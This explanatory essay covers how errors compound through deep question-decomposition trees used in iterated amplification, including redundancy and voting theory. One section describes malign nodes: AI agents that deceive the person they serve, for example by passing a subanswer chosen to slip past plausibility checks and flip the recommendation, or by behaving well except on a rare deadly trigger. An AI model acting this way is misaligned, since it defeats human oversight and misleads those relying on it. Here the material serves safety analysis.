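# How errors and misleading answers spread through deep question-decomposition trees

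## Decomposition trees and the ways a node can fail

Question decomposition is a way of answering a question that is too large for one person or machine to answer well in a single attempt. Someone splits the question into subquestions, splits those again where they are still too large, and combines the answers level by level to answer the original question. Large organizations already work roughly like this. AI safety researchers adopted the method because it might let people supervise AI systems on tasks that no human can judge directly. Much of the theory comes from Paul Christiano, who formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

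The method is vulnerable to errors because every combined answer depends on the answers beneath it, and whoever combines them usually sees only a short summary of work that others did. A tree of thousands or millions of answers will contain some wrong ones. Their effect on the final answer depends on how many there are and why they are wrong.

### A question split over two levels

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the comparison of two public transit designs as an example of a task beyond human scale. Unaided human judgments may be far from the best possible, and learning from outcomes takes about ten years per data point. The paper therefore splits the question into the designs' usefulness, cost and risks, then divides usefulness and cost further, down to items such as delays and the cost of comparable projects.

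A simplified example with invented figures is enough to follow the answers. Suppose a city must choose between a tram line and a network of express buses.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which design is better? | The tram |
| 1 | Which is more useful, and by how much? | The tram: 15,000 more trips a day, fewer delays |
| 1 | Which costs more over thirty years, and by how much? | The tram, by 500 million dollars |
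| 2 | How many trips a day will each carry? | Tram 60,000; buses 45,000 |
| 2 | How often will each run late? | Tram 4% of trips; buses 12% |
| 2 | What will each cost to build? | Tram 900 million; buses 300 million |
| 2 | What will each cost to run for thirty years? | Tram 600 million; buses 700 million |

Each row is a *node*, meaning one call to a person or model that answers a question, with or without asking subquestions. A *subanswer* is the answer a node returns to the node that asked it. The root and the two nodes at level 1 are *aggregating nodes*, because they form their answers from the answers below them. The tree's *depth*, the number of levels below the root, is two. Its *branching factor*, the number of subquestions each aggregating node asks, is also two.

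The cost node adds up its subanswers and reports a difference of 500 million dollars. The root compares that with 15,000 extra trips a day and calculates a price of about 3 dollars per extra trip. If its limit is 5 dollars per extra trip, it recommends the tram. That limit is a value judgment, which fact-finding at the lower levels can't supply. Christiano and colleagues likewise note that, in their own version, whoever combines the subanswers has to decide how to weigh benefits against each other and which risks to accept.

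Suppose that the tram will actually cost 1.9 billion dollars to build. With that figure, the difference would have been 1.5 billion dollars, each extra trip would have cost about 9 dollars, and the root would have recommended the buses. Three of the seven answers are therefore wrong, but only the construction node made a mistake. The cost node added correctly, and the root reasoned correctly from what it received. The *per-node error rate*, ε, is the probability that a node errs when everything it received is correct, so it counts only mistakes like the construction node's. The probability that the root is wrong is a separate quantity and can be much larger than ε.

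### Amplification, distillation and HCH

A person could check seven nodes by hand, but the trees in AI safety research are far larger. They arise from a method of training models, so nobody draws them up in advance.

One half of that training scheme is *capability amplification*, which combines many calls to a weaker agent into a slower, more capable one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system that replies "I don't know" when someone asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person then asks it how one measures solubility, how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system could answer each of these smaller questions but not the original one. Efficiency does not matter at this stage. Christiano supposes that one run of the weak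 agent takes a second, and he gives the amplified version a day.

The other half, *distillation*, makes the result fast again. Christiano and colleagues have a human H and several copies of a model X answer questions together, then train X on the recorded questions and answers until it can predict the group's answers by itself. AI developers now use the word more widely. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* applies it to training any model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, and describes the practice as cheap.

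The improved X then replaces the old copies, the human works with the new ones, and the cycle repeats. Ajeya Cotra's guest post on the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares this to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a computationally intensive search improves on the moves that a neural network proposes, and the network learns to predict the moves the search will choose. But Go differs in having rules that determine who won, so a bad habit eventually leads to lost games. Christiano and colleagues have no such external measure in the cases they ultimately care about, where what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human combines subanswers. A mistake that the human accepts goes into the next round's training data as if it were correct.

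Each round of the cycle adds a level to the tree. The model starts out unable to do anything, so in the first round the human answers alone, and the model learns to answer as that one human would. In the second round the human consults two copies of the model, so the group does the work of three humans. In the third round each copy does the work of three humans, which brings the total to seven, arranged in the same shape as the transit tree. Each round doubles the previous total and adds one. A reader of Cotra's post gives the total after n rounds as 2ⁿ − 1, which passes one billion at thirty rounds, yet the human at the top never reads more than two subanswers in a round.

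Christiano (2016) states the argument without fixing the number of helpers. The first amplified agent is a simple computation that calls on the human. The second calls on the human and the first agent, and substituting in the first agent's computation leaves a computation that calls only on the human. The same substitution works at every later step. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which he describes as very similar to *HCH*.

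HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's idealized version of the whole process. A human answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that same human would answer with the machine's help. Hubinger (2020) calls it "a massive tree of humans" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He adds that training reaches this ideal only with a perfect predictor, which would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

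Christiano and colleagues perform a single step of decomposition in each training iteration and discard the tree afterwards, so the trained model is not itself a tree. They expect that it may solve a problem quite differently from the human. An analysis of errors in trees therefore applies more directly to the target that the model learns to imitate than to the model. It applies fully to systems that run their decomposition each time they answer.

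There are two reasons to expect deep trees. First, each round needs to bring only a small gain, which makes for many rounds. Christiano and colleagues are content if ten agents together do 10% better than one. Second, some tasks seem to require deep trees. Christiano (2016) imagines writing a very good textbook on general relativity with people who have never learned calculus and who each work for one day. No single person could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over a great many people, and he calls this a hard problem. Errors would also be hard to correct, since there may be nobody at any node who knows enough to recognize a mistake about relativity.

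### Random, systematic and adversarial failures

The construction node in the transit tree should have returned 1,900 million dollars for the tram. It can fail in ways that look alike at the nodes above it.

The node may miscopy the figure, dropping the leading digit and reporting 900 million. When the cost node asks again, it gets the correct answer, 1,900 million. This is a *random error*, meaning an error that disappears on a rerun. Tired people make such errors, and so do language models whose output is partly random.

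The node may also use a bad method. Suppose it estimates the cost from comparable projects, as Christiano and colleagues' decomposition does, but uses the budgets that cities announced before building instead of what they eventually paid. It will report 900 million every time it is asked. This is a *systematic error*, and it often leads to *correlated errors*, where several nodes are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. If the node that estimates running costs relies on the same announced budgets, its figure will also be too low, and the two estimates will seem to confirm each other. Distillation makes correlated errors more likely because it fills the tree with copies of the same model, X.

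A subanswer may also be *adversarial*, meaning it was chosen to mislead the node that receives it. Suppose a construction company has planted a misleading document among the project files, or the node itself is biased toward the tram, and the subanswer is 1,200 million dollars with a plausible breakdown. At that figure an extra trip costs about 4.90 dollars, just under the root's limit of 5. An accidental error might as easily have produced 19,000 million, which the cost node would have questioned, but whoever chose 1,200 million wanted a figure that would pass inspection and still change the recommendation.

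A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, so a claim that a technique "reduces errors" in a decomposition tree means little unless it specifies which errors. Asking three copies of the construction node and taking the majority figure protects well against dropped digits. It does not help when all three consult the same announced budgets, and it makes matters slightly worse because their agreement makes the wrong figure look more reliable. Better cost data would fix the bad method but leave the slips as frequent as before. A plausibility check catches wildly wrong numbers, but an adversary who knows about the check will avoid them.

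Two nodes with the same measured error rate can fail in different ways. One might fail on a random 1% of runs, whatever the question, while another fails every time on 1% of questions. Both score about 99% on a test that asks each question once, so telling them apart requires running the same questions repeatedly. The second node is far more dangerous when an adversary chooses the questions, because the adversary can search for the ones on which it fails and ask only those.

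### Corrigible and malign nodes

Christiano uses two further terms to describe what a node is trying to do. A *corrigible* agent, in his sense, is honest and cooperative toward the person it serves, and helps that person notice and correct mistakes. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for a machine that lets people switch it off. A corrigible node can still make mistakes. For example, a corrigible construction node that relied on announced budgets would give the wrong figure, but it would say where the figure came from and help to replace it.

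A *malign* agent competently works against the interests of the person it serves. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano distinguishes a system that is trying to do what people want from one that is working at cross purposes to them. His most extreme example is a system that seems to work well but decides, once in every quadrillion decisions, to start killing all the humans. Good average performance would not rule this out. Such behavior can surface because circumstances change and the rare trigger becomes common, or because the system makes enough decisions for the bad one to come up. The example matters for amplification because a very deep tree makes a great many decisions for each question it answers.

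Malign nodes and adversarial subanswers often go together, but neither implies the other. A node that is not malign still passes on a misleading figure if it relied on the planted document. A malign node may answer correctly nearly all the time, with bad behavior that occurs at random or whenever a particular input appears.

The case for amplification also assumes that nodes may be mistaken but not malign. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people, since every copy is trained only to solve its assigned problem and nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. This seems right when nodes are merely mistaken, but it is false when the tree contains a malign node. Cotra's post therefore lists a condition for success: amplification must be able to call an agent many times without introducing unintended aims.

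### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence about how decomposition trees fail varies widely in strength. Mathematical derivations show exactly how errors accumulate or cancel under a given assumption, such as that nodes fail independently with probability ε, but they cannot show whether real people or models fail independently. Christiano's proposed remedies (reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution) are designs supported by argument. They describe how one might build a safer tree and what would have to be true for it to work.

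Experiments measure what happened with particular people, models and tasks, and the results may not generalize far. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm to do the decomposition in their experiments, and they say the results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Records of failures in working systems come closest to ordinary use, but several things have usually gone wrong at once, and there is no comparison run to show which of them mattered.

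## How per-node errors add up with depth

A large tree makes many thousands of calls, so some will probably go wrong even if each node errs only once in a thousand calls. How often the final answer is wrong depends on how often nodes err and how often their errors reach the root uncorrected. These two factors are easiest to consider separately, assuming at first that all nodes err independently and at the same rate ε.

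### The chance that no node errs

A node that errs with probability ε gets its own step right with probability 1 − ε. Two independent nodes both get theirs right with probability (1 − ε)², and all N nodes of a tree do so with probability

(1 − ε)^N.

For small ε, this probability is close to e^(−εN), so it depends almost entirely on εN, the expected number of mistakes. The chance of a flawless tree falls below one half when εN reaches about 0.7. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same baseline for multi-step language-model agents, where at 99% accuracy per step the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

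N grows quickly with depth. A tree with a branching factor of 10 and a depth of 3 has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. At ε = 0.001, the chance that at least one node makes an error is 1 − 0.999^1,111, or about 67%. At the same rate, the chance for the seven-node transit tree is 0.7%. Adding one more level to the large tree brings it to 11,111 nodes, and the chance of no errors falls to about 1 in 67,000.

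Errors can add up in any long task, however people organize it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that call themselves on subtasks, points out that one mistake could also spread through a single chain of reasoning of the same length. A tree of 1,111 nodes should therefore be compared with 1,111 steps of work done some other way.

The formula gives the chance that the whole tree is free of errors, but a tree with a mistake in it can still return the right answer. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) applied a similar formula to the material a language-model agent accumulates and concluded that the formula is "too harsh" because one wrong fact in a long context usually doesn't make the agent fail.

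### How errors pass from level to level

Suppose the node in the transit tree that estimates delays reports that the tram will run late on 5% of trips, when the right figure is 4%. The usefulness node, one level up, still reports that the tram will have fewer delays than the buses, so the error goes no further and the recommendation does not change.

Let s be the chance that one wrong subanswer spoils its parent's answer, and let b be the branching factor. A parent can be wrong through its own mistake, with probability ε. It can also be wrong because of any of its b subanswers. If each is wrong with probability p, each spoils the parent with probability s·p. When these probabilities are small they simply add:

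error at the next level ≈ ε + b·s × (error at the level below).

A leaf has nothing below it, so its error is ε. One level up the error is ε(1 + bs), two levels up it is ε(1 + bs + (bs)²), and each further level adds another power of bs. If bs is less than 1, the added terms shrink and the error approaches a limit of ε/(1 − bs) as the tree gets deeper. If bs is exactly 1, each level adds another ε. If bs is greater than 1, the error grows exponentially with depth.

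With b = 10 and s = 0.05, bs is 0.5 and the error settles near 2ε at any depth. With s = 0.2, bs is 2 and the error roughly doubles per level, reaching 2,047ε after ten levels. At ε = 0.001 that would be a probability of 205%, which is impossible. The approximation has broken down because it counts a parent twice when two subanswers spoil it, and this happens often once wrong answers are common. If subanswers fail independently, the full version is

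error at the next level = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − s × error below)^b.

When s = 1, every wrong subanswer makes its parent wrong, and we recover the no-error formula. The table shows how often the root is wrong when b = 10 and ε = 0.001.

| Depth | Nodes | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2, approximate | s = 0.2, full | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 11 | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 1.1% |
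| 3 | 1,111 | 0.19% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 111,111 | 0.20% | 6.3% | 6.0% | about 100% |
| 8 | 111 million | 0.20% | 51% | 35% | about 100% |
| 10 | 11 billion | 0.20% | 205% | 66% | about 100% |

In trees deeper than ten levels, the full figure for s = 0.2 climbs to about 84% and stays there. A link between two nodes is open if an error in the lower answer would spoil the upper one. The root is wrong if it makes a mistake itself or if any node connected to it by open links does. Each aggregating node has bs open links below it on average. With s = 0.05, the group of nodes connected to the root by open links soon stops growing, and it averages only about two nodes, including the root, even in a tree of 11 billion. With s = 0.2, there is an 84% chance that the group keeps growing all the way down, and in a deep enough tree it will then almost certainly contain a mistake.

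A smaller ε only postpones this. Making every node a thousand times more reliable allows about ten more levels, since ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Mathematicians call this kind of growth a Galton–Watson branching process. *FoE* (2026) uses it to describe errors inside a single model's reasoning, where an early mistake leads to others as the model reuses its own results.

The two regimes also differ in where the root's wrong answers come from. An error at a node k levels down affects the root with probability s^k, but there are b^k such nodes. In the 1,111-node tree with s = 0.05, the root's own mistakes account for 53% of its wrong answers and the thousand leaves for 7%. With s = 0.2, the root's own mistakes account for 7% and the leaves for 53%, so making the leaves more accurate would help this tree much more than the first.

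*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when interactions between agents amplify errors and when they dampen them. In this simple model, errors grow when bs is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives a similar condition for agents that exchange messages in a network of any shape. Errors grow at first if the rate at which agents adopt them, multiplied by a measure of how connected the network is, exceeds the rate at which agents correct them. The value of s is hard to determine for real people and models.

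Some evidence suggests that one can measure how each node handles errors separately and then combine the results, as the recursion does. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of language-model agents on the same questions with and without an injected error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They fitted each agent's response to changes in its input, multiplied the responses along every path to the final answer, and added up the paths. The predictions ranked conditions by their sensitivity to errors with a mean correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. The scores measure how much an answer's content changes, not how often it is wrong, so they support combining nodes this way but don't provide a value for s.

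### Growth over amplification rounds

In iterated amplification, each round's model carries its failures into the next round. In the worst case, any bad call spoils the result, so s = 1. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, works through this case for a single round. If a system behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time, combining ten of its decisions fails 9.6% of the time.

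Suppose the process repeats, with each round multiplying the number of calls by ten, and the original agent fails once in 100 million calls. After six rounds the amplified agent fails 1% of the time. After seven rounds it fails 9.5% of the time, after eight about 63%, and after nine almost always. Testing the original agent would give little warning, because even ten million test runs would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

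Distillation makes this growth harder to see, because a single call to a faithful imitation fails as often as the whole group it imitates. Imperfect imitation also adds mistakes. If each round multiplies the previous failure rate by ten and adds a fixed amount for these mistakes, the mistakes from the earliest rounds grow the most.

This growth depends heavily on the assumption that any bad call spoils the combined answer. If a bad call does so only with probability s, the failure rate grows by a factor of about 10s per round and stops growing once s is below 0.1. An s that low may be achievable for an honest mistake in a cost estimate, but it is harder to defend when an answer is deliberately written to mislead the person combining the answers.

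### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that nodes fail independently and at the same rate, that nobody checks their answers, and that s is the same everywhere. Probably none of these assumptions holds exactly, and departures from them can make the figures either too high or too low.

Correlated errors can make a flawless tree more common. If all the nodes failed together 0.1% of the time and never otherwise, the 1,111-node tree would be flawless 99.9% of the time instead of 33%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that dependence can also make a flawless run much less likely than it would be with independent errors. Its formula, which holds in either case, replaces ε at each step with the chance that the step fails, given that no earlier step has.

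The approximate recursion is less sensitive to correlation. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the errors are correlated. (*FoE* uses the same inequality to bound the chance of a wrong final answer.) Correlation can therefore raise the root's error above the recursion's figure only by raising s. It may well raise s, because a parent whose subanswers are all wrong in the same way has no correct one to compare them with.

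A mistake can also reach the root by more than one route. In a pure tree, each subanswer goes to one parent, but real tasks often share intermediate results. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested agents on cross-border sales tax, where the classification of the goods feeds the choice of jurisdiction, the tax rate and the exemption check. The final decision on who accounts for the tax depends on all of these, so a wrong classification is more likely to affect it than if the classification fed only one step.

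Differences in error rate between nodes matter mainly because of where they fall in the tree. A mistake near the root passes through fewer later steps that could remove it, so the average ε understates the risk of a wrong final answer if combining answers is harder than looking up facts. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) measures separate success rates for splitting a problem, solving its smallest parts and merging the results. Splitting can also lower ε at the leaves. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) finds that the error due to the model itself can grow faster than the length of the input. If it grew with the square of the length, cutting a text into ten equal pieces would reduce this error a hundredfold on each piece, and the ten pieces together would contribute a tenth of the original error. Whether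 this reduction outweighs the added risk of errors in merging depends on the task.

An error may also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this effect for a model that reads its own earlier steps. In the sketch, each step's failure rate is a base rate plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier failure rates, so it grows by a factor of 1 + c per step. With c = 0.05, the fiftieth step would be about eleven times as likely to fail as the first. The paper did not fit c to data, but the effect seems real. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like it appeared in 20% to 48% of failures on three sets of agent tasks, and *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that one small model did far worse at depth six when its own mistakes remained in its context. Trees have an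 advantage here because a fresh node receives a short subanswer instead of the whole history of mistakes behind it.

The recursion also treats every answer as either right or wrong, but a wrong answer can get worse as agents pass it on. In a chain where each agent receives one subanswer, b is 1, so bs cannot exceed 1 and the probability of error grows by at most ε per step. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) instead scores how much false content each agent in a chain produces, and that amount can grow from one agent to the next even when the number of wrong answers does not.

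Checking usually helps, and it can affect either s or ε. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that pass on an upstream error, agents that correct it, and agents that replace a correct upstream answer with a wrong one. Passing errors on raises s and correcting them lowers it, while replacing a correct answer is a new error, which counts toward ε. Telling a node to be more suspicious of its subanswers may therefore both lower s and raise ε.

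### Why the aggregating node matters as much as ε

A tree with ten levels below the root, b = 10, s = 0.2 and ε of one in 100,000 has a root error of about 2%. If every node caught 60% of its own mistakes, the root error would fall to about 0.8%. If aggregating nodes caught 60% of the wrong subanswers that would have spoiled their answers, s would fall to 0.08 and the root error to about 0.005%. The second change reduces the error far more because it applies again at every level. In a tree with only one level below the root, the first change helps more, reducing the root error from 3ε to 1.2ε, compared with 1.8ε for the second.

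The value of s also depends on how a node uses its subanswers. The cost node in the transit tree adds figures together, so any large error in a figure carries into the total. The root compares two designs, so an error too small to reverse the comparison doesn't affect its answer. A node that averages ten estimates depends less on each than one that averages two, so s may fall as b rises, which would make a wide tree less fragile than a fixed s implies.

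But a low s isn't always good, because a node that ignores its subanswers has s = 0 and learns nothing from them. In Rong He's data, a research agent that received a single search result carried it into its next step only 57% of the time. If information were lost at that rate each time it passed up a level, a two-level tree would keep 57% of what a single agent reading everything would keep, and a three-level tree would keep 33%. Some of the dropped results were probably irrelevant, so the real loss is smaller. Still, anyone measuring s should also measure how often a node uses a correct subanswer.

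The argument for depth in He's paper depends on the same filtering. The paper argues that depth protects the root because a root that reads 100 summaries has fewer chances to pick up an error than one that reads 10,000 findings. At ε = 0.001, the chance that everything the root reads is correct rises from 0.005% to 90%. But this assumes that a summary of 100 findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If every wrong finding made its summary wrong, almost 10% of the summaries would be wrong, and the root would be no better off than before. Depth therefore protects the root only to the extent that the intermediate nodes filter out errors.

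The paper compares this with older work on circuits built from unreliable parts, where a similar threshold appears when the number of inputs multiplied by the share of information each transmits equals 1. More inputs help in those circuits because the inputs are copies, and a correct copy can make up for a faulty one. In a decomposition tree, each subanswer addresses a different question, so the others cannot replace one that is wrong. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that copying only the last node does not solve this, because every copy receives the same upstream error.

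## What redundancy can and cannot correct in theory

Copying every node can correct errors that copying only the last node would leave in place, as long as a vote settles each answer before the next node reads it. Suppose three copies of each node answer the same question, and a voter passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. Suppose also that the copies err independently with probability ε, and that copies which err always give the same wrong answer, the worst case for voting. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies err, with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three do, with probability ε³. Adding these gives

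error after voting = 3ε² − 2ε³.

At ε = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million. The chance of any error in the 1,111-node tree falls from 67% to about 0.3%, but this takes 3,333 calls instead of 1,111. With five copies the leading term is 10ε³, or 1 in 100 million, and a tree of 111,111 nodes would contain an error only 0.1% of the time.

It matters where the votes take place. If every mistake reaches the root, running the whole tree three times and voting on the final answers would lower accuracy from 33% for a single run to 25%, the chance that at least two of the three runs are right.

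Voting lowers ε, but its effect on s, the chance that a wrong subanswer spoils its parent's answer, depends on why the parent is misled. All three copies of the parent receive the same wrong subanswer. If each copy is independently misled by it on 20% of runs, the majority is misled about 10% of the time, and with b = 10 subquestions per node, bs drops from 2 to just above 1. But if 20% of wrong subanswers mislead every copy and the rest mislead none, s stays at 0.2.

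### When the voter errs too

So far the voter has been perfect. John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, dropped that assumption in studying how machines and nervous systems could work with unreliable parts. His majority gate takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the answer that most of them give, except that with some fixed probability it outputs the opposite. Call that probability v, and let a be the chance that each input is wrong. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

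new error = v + (1 − 2v)(3a² − 2a³).

An output can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it. If a voter errs 1% of the time and the three copies it votes among each err 10% of the time, one vote brings the error down to 3.7%. A second layer, voting among three separate results of the first, brings it to 1.4%, a third to 1.06% and a fourth to 1.03%, where it stays however many layers follow. Von Neumann's formula for the level at which the error stops changing is ½(1 − √((1 − 6v)/(1 − 2v))), where v is the voter's error rate. For v = 0.01, this gives 1.03%.

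When v is above 1/6, the formula has no real solution because the voter's noise outweighs the benefit of voting. If the copies are only slightly better than a coin toss, a three-way vote multiplies their advantage over chance by about 1.5, and the voter's noise multiplies it by 1 − 2v. The advantage persists through many layers only if 1.5(1 − 2v) is more than 1, so v must be below 1/6. With a noisier voter, the output approaches a coin toss as layers are added.

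Votes with more inputs tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for any odd number k of inputs:

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. For k = 3 this gives 1/6, which Hajek and Weller had proved in 1991. For k = 5 it gives 7/30, about 23%, and it approaches one half slowly as k grows. Below the limit, tree-shaped circuits can compute every yes-or-no function with an error rate that stays below some fixed value under one half. At or above it, tree-shaped circuits of such gates cannot do this for every function.

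An error rate just under one half is of little practical use, and a tree also has to do other computation between votes. A node that adds two different costs cannot use one to check the other, so its inputs' errors accumulate. Von Neumann's proof for circuits that alternate computation with voting therefore needed components that err less than 0.73% of the time. It also needed a huge number of them. Copies that take input from the same voter all inherit its errors, so he gave each copy its own voters and its own copies of everything below. This roughly triples the circuit with each added step of depth. At 160 steps, the circuit needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

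Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, avoids this minimum error rate by never reducing an answer to a single line. A bundle of lines carries each answer, which counts as a yes if at least 93% of the lines are on and as a no if at most 7% are. With components that err 0.5% of the time, a multiplexed operation fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 lines and about 3 times in 10 billion with 10,000. A decomposition tree that used multiplexing would return thousands of answers at the root, and someone would still have to count them correctly.

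How much this matters for a decomposition tree depends on what does the voting. A short program that checks whether answers match exactly hardly ever fails, but a model that judges whether two differently worded cost estimates agree will sometimes be wrong. If it were wrong 1% of the time, voting would raise each node's error in the 1,111-node tree from 0.1% to 1% and cut the chance of a flawless tree from 33% to about 1 in 70,000.

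### Voting until one answer leads by k

A fixed panel of copies uses as many calls on an easy question as on a disputed one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead keep asking copies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Here k is the lead in votes, not the number of inputs to a gate.

To find how often the right answer wins, suppose each independent vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead after n wrong votes. Its probability is p^(n+k)(1 − p)^n. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer finishes k ahead, and the probability of this mirror image is p^n(1 − p)^(n+k). The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever n is, so the right answer is also that many times as likely to win as to lose.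 One of the two must eventually win, so

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table shows the result for p = 0.99. The average number of calls is close to k/(2p − 1).

| Lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 2.0 |
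| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the lead k must be 4. Raising k by one makes errors 99 times rarer and allows about 99 times as many steps, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of 5 is just enough for a billion steps. The number of calls per step depends much more on p, the accuracy of a single vote, than on the number of steps. At p = 0.6, the million-step target needs a lead of 40 and about 200 calls per step.

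If p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win under the same formula. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 16% of the time with a lead of 4 and under 2% of the time with a lead of 10. Because p is the accuracy on one particular question, an average can hide this problem. Suppose a node is right 99.6% of the time on most questions but only 40% of the time on a difficult 1% of them. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but with a lead of 4 it would get more than 80% of the difficult questions wrong, and a million-step task would contain over 8,000 mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a voting scheme for language models, recommends splitting such questions further or giving them to a more capable model. That is sensible advice, but someone first has to identify the difficult questions, and the votes don't reveal them when all the copies agree on a wrong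 answer.

The threshold is lower when wrong answers differ from one another. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, proposed choosing the most common answer even without a majority. If five of eleven programs give the correct output and the other six split evenly between two wrong ones, no output has a majority, but the most common one is correct. With r possible outputs and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, adding programs helps whenever p is above 1/r. For yes-or-no questions the threshold is still one half, because there is only one possible wrong answer. They also warn that if one conspicuous fault accounts for most of the errors, a question with many possible outputs behaves like one with few.

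### Failures that every copy shares

Suppose that with probability c something makes all the copies of a node give the same wrong answer, and that otherwise they err independently. Three-way voting then leaves an error of

c + (1 − c)(3ε² − 2ε³).

Adding more copies cannot bring this below c. If a shared flaw affects one question in 10,000 (c = 0.0001) and ε = 0.001, the 1,111-node tree contains an error about 11% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the copies share no flaw.

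*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) writes this floor as ρε, where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. A correlation of 0.1 at ε = 0.001 gives the c of 0.0001 used here. The paper's model compares using a budget for more copies with using it for longer thinking by one agent. With enough copies, voting is more accurate if its shared-failure floor is lower than the error that remains however long the single agent thinks.

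It is hard to show that c is small enough. To keep the failure rate of the 1,111-node tree below 1%, c must be under about 1 in 110,000, and ruling out a higher value with 95% confidence takes about 330,000 test questions with no shared failures. Butler and Finelli make this objection to voting among separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the reliability life-critical systems require, experiments cannot establish that the programs fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that calls to a model with different random seeds fail independently, but a new seed changes only the random choices in an answer, not the model's training or the wording of the question.

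### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from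 those of a well-tested reference program.

Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. At these rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Several students made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

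One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which can make programs fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Suppose each program fails on 0.1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together once in a million inputs. If all the failures fall on a hard 1% of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, two fail together once in 10,000. More votes would still help in this case, because each program is right 90% of the time even on the hard inputs, but not on inputs where most programs make the same mistake.

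The experiment covered one small problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the technique objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

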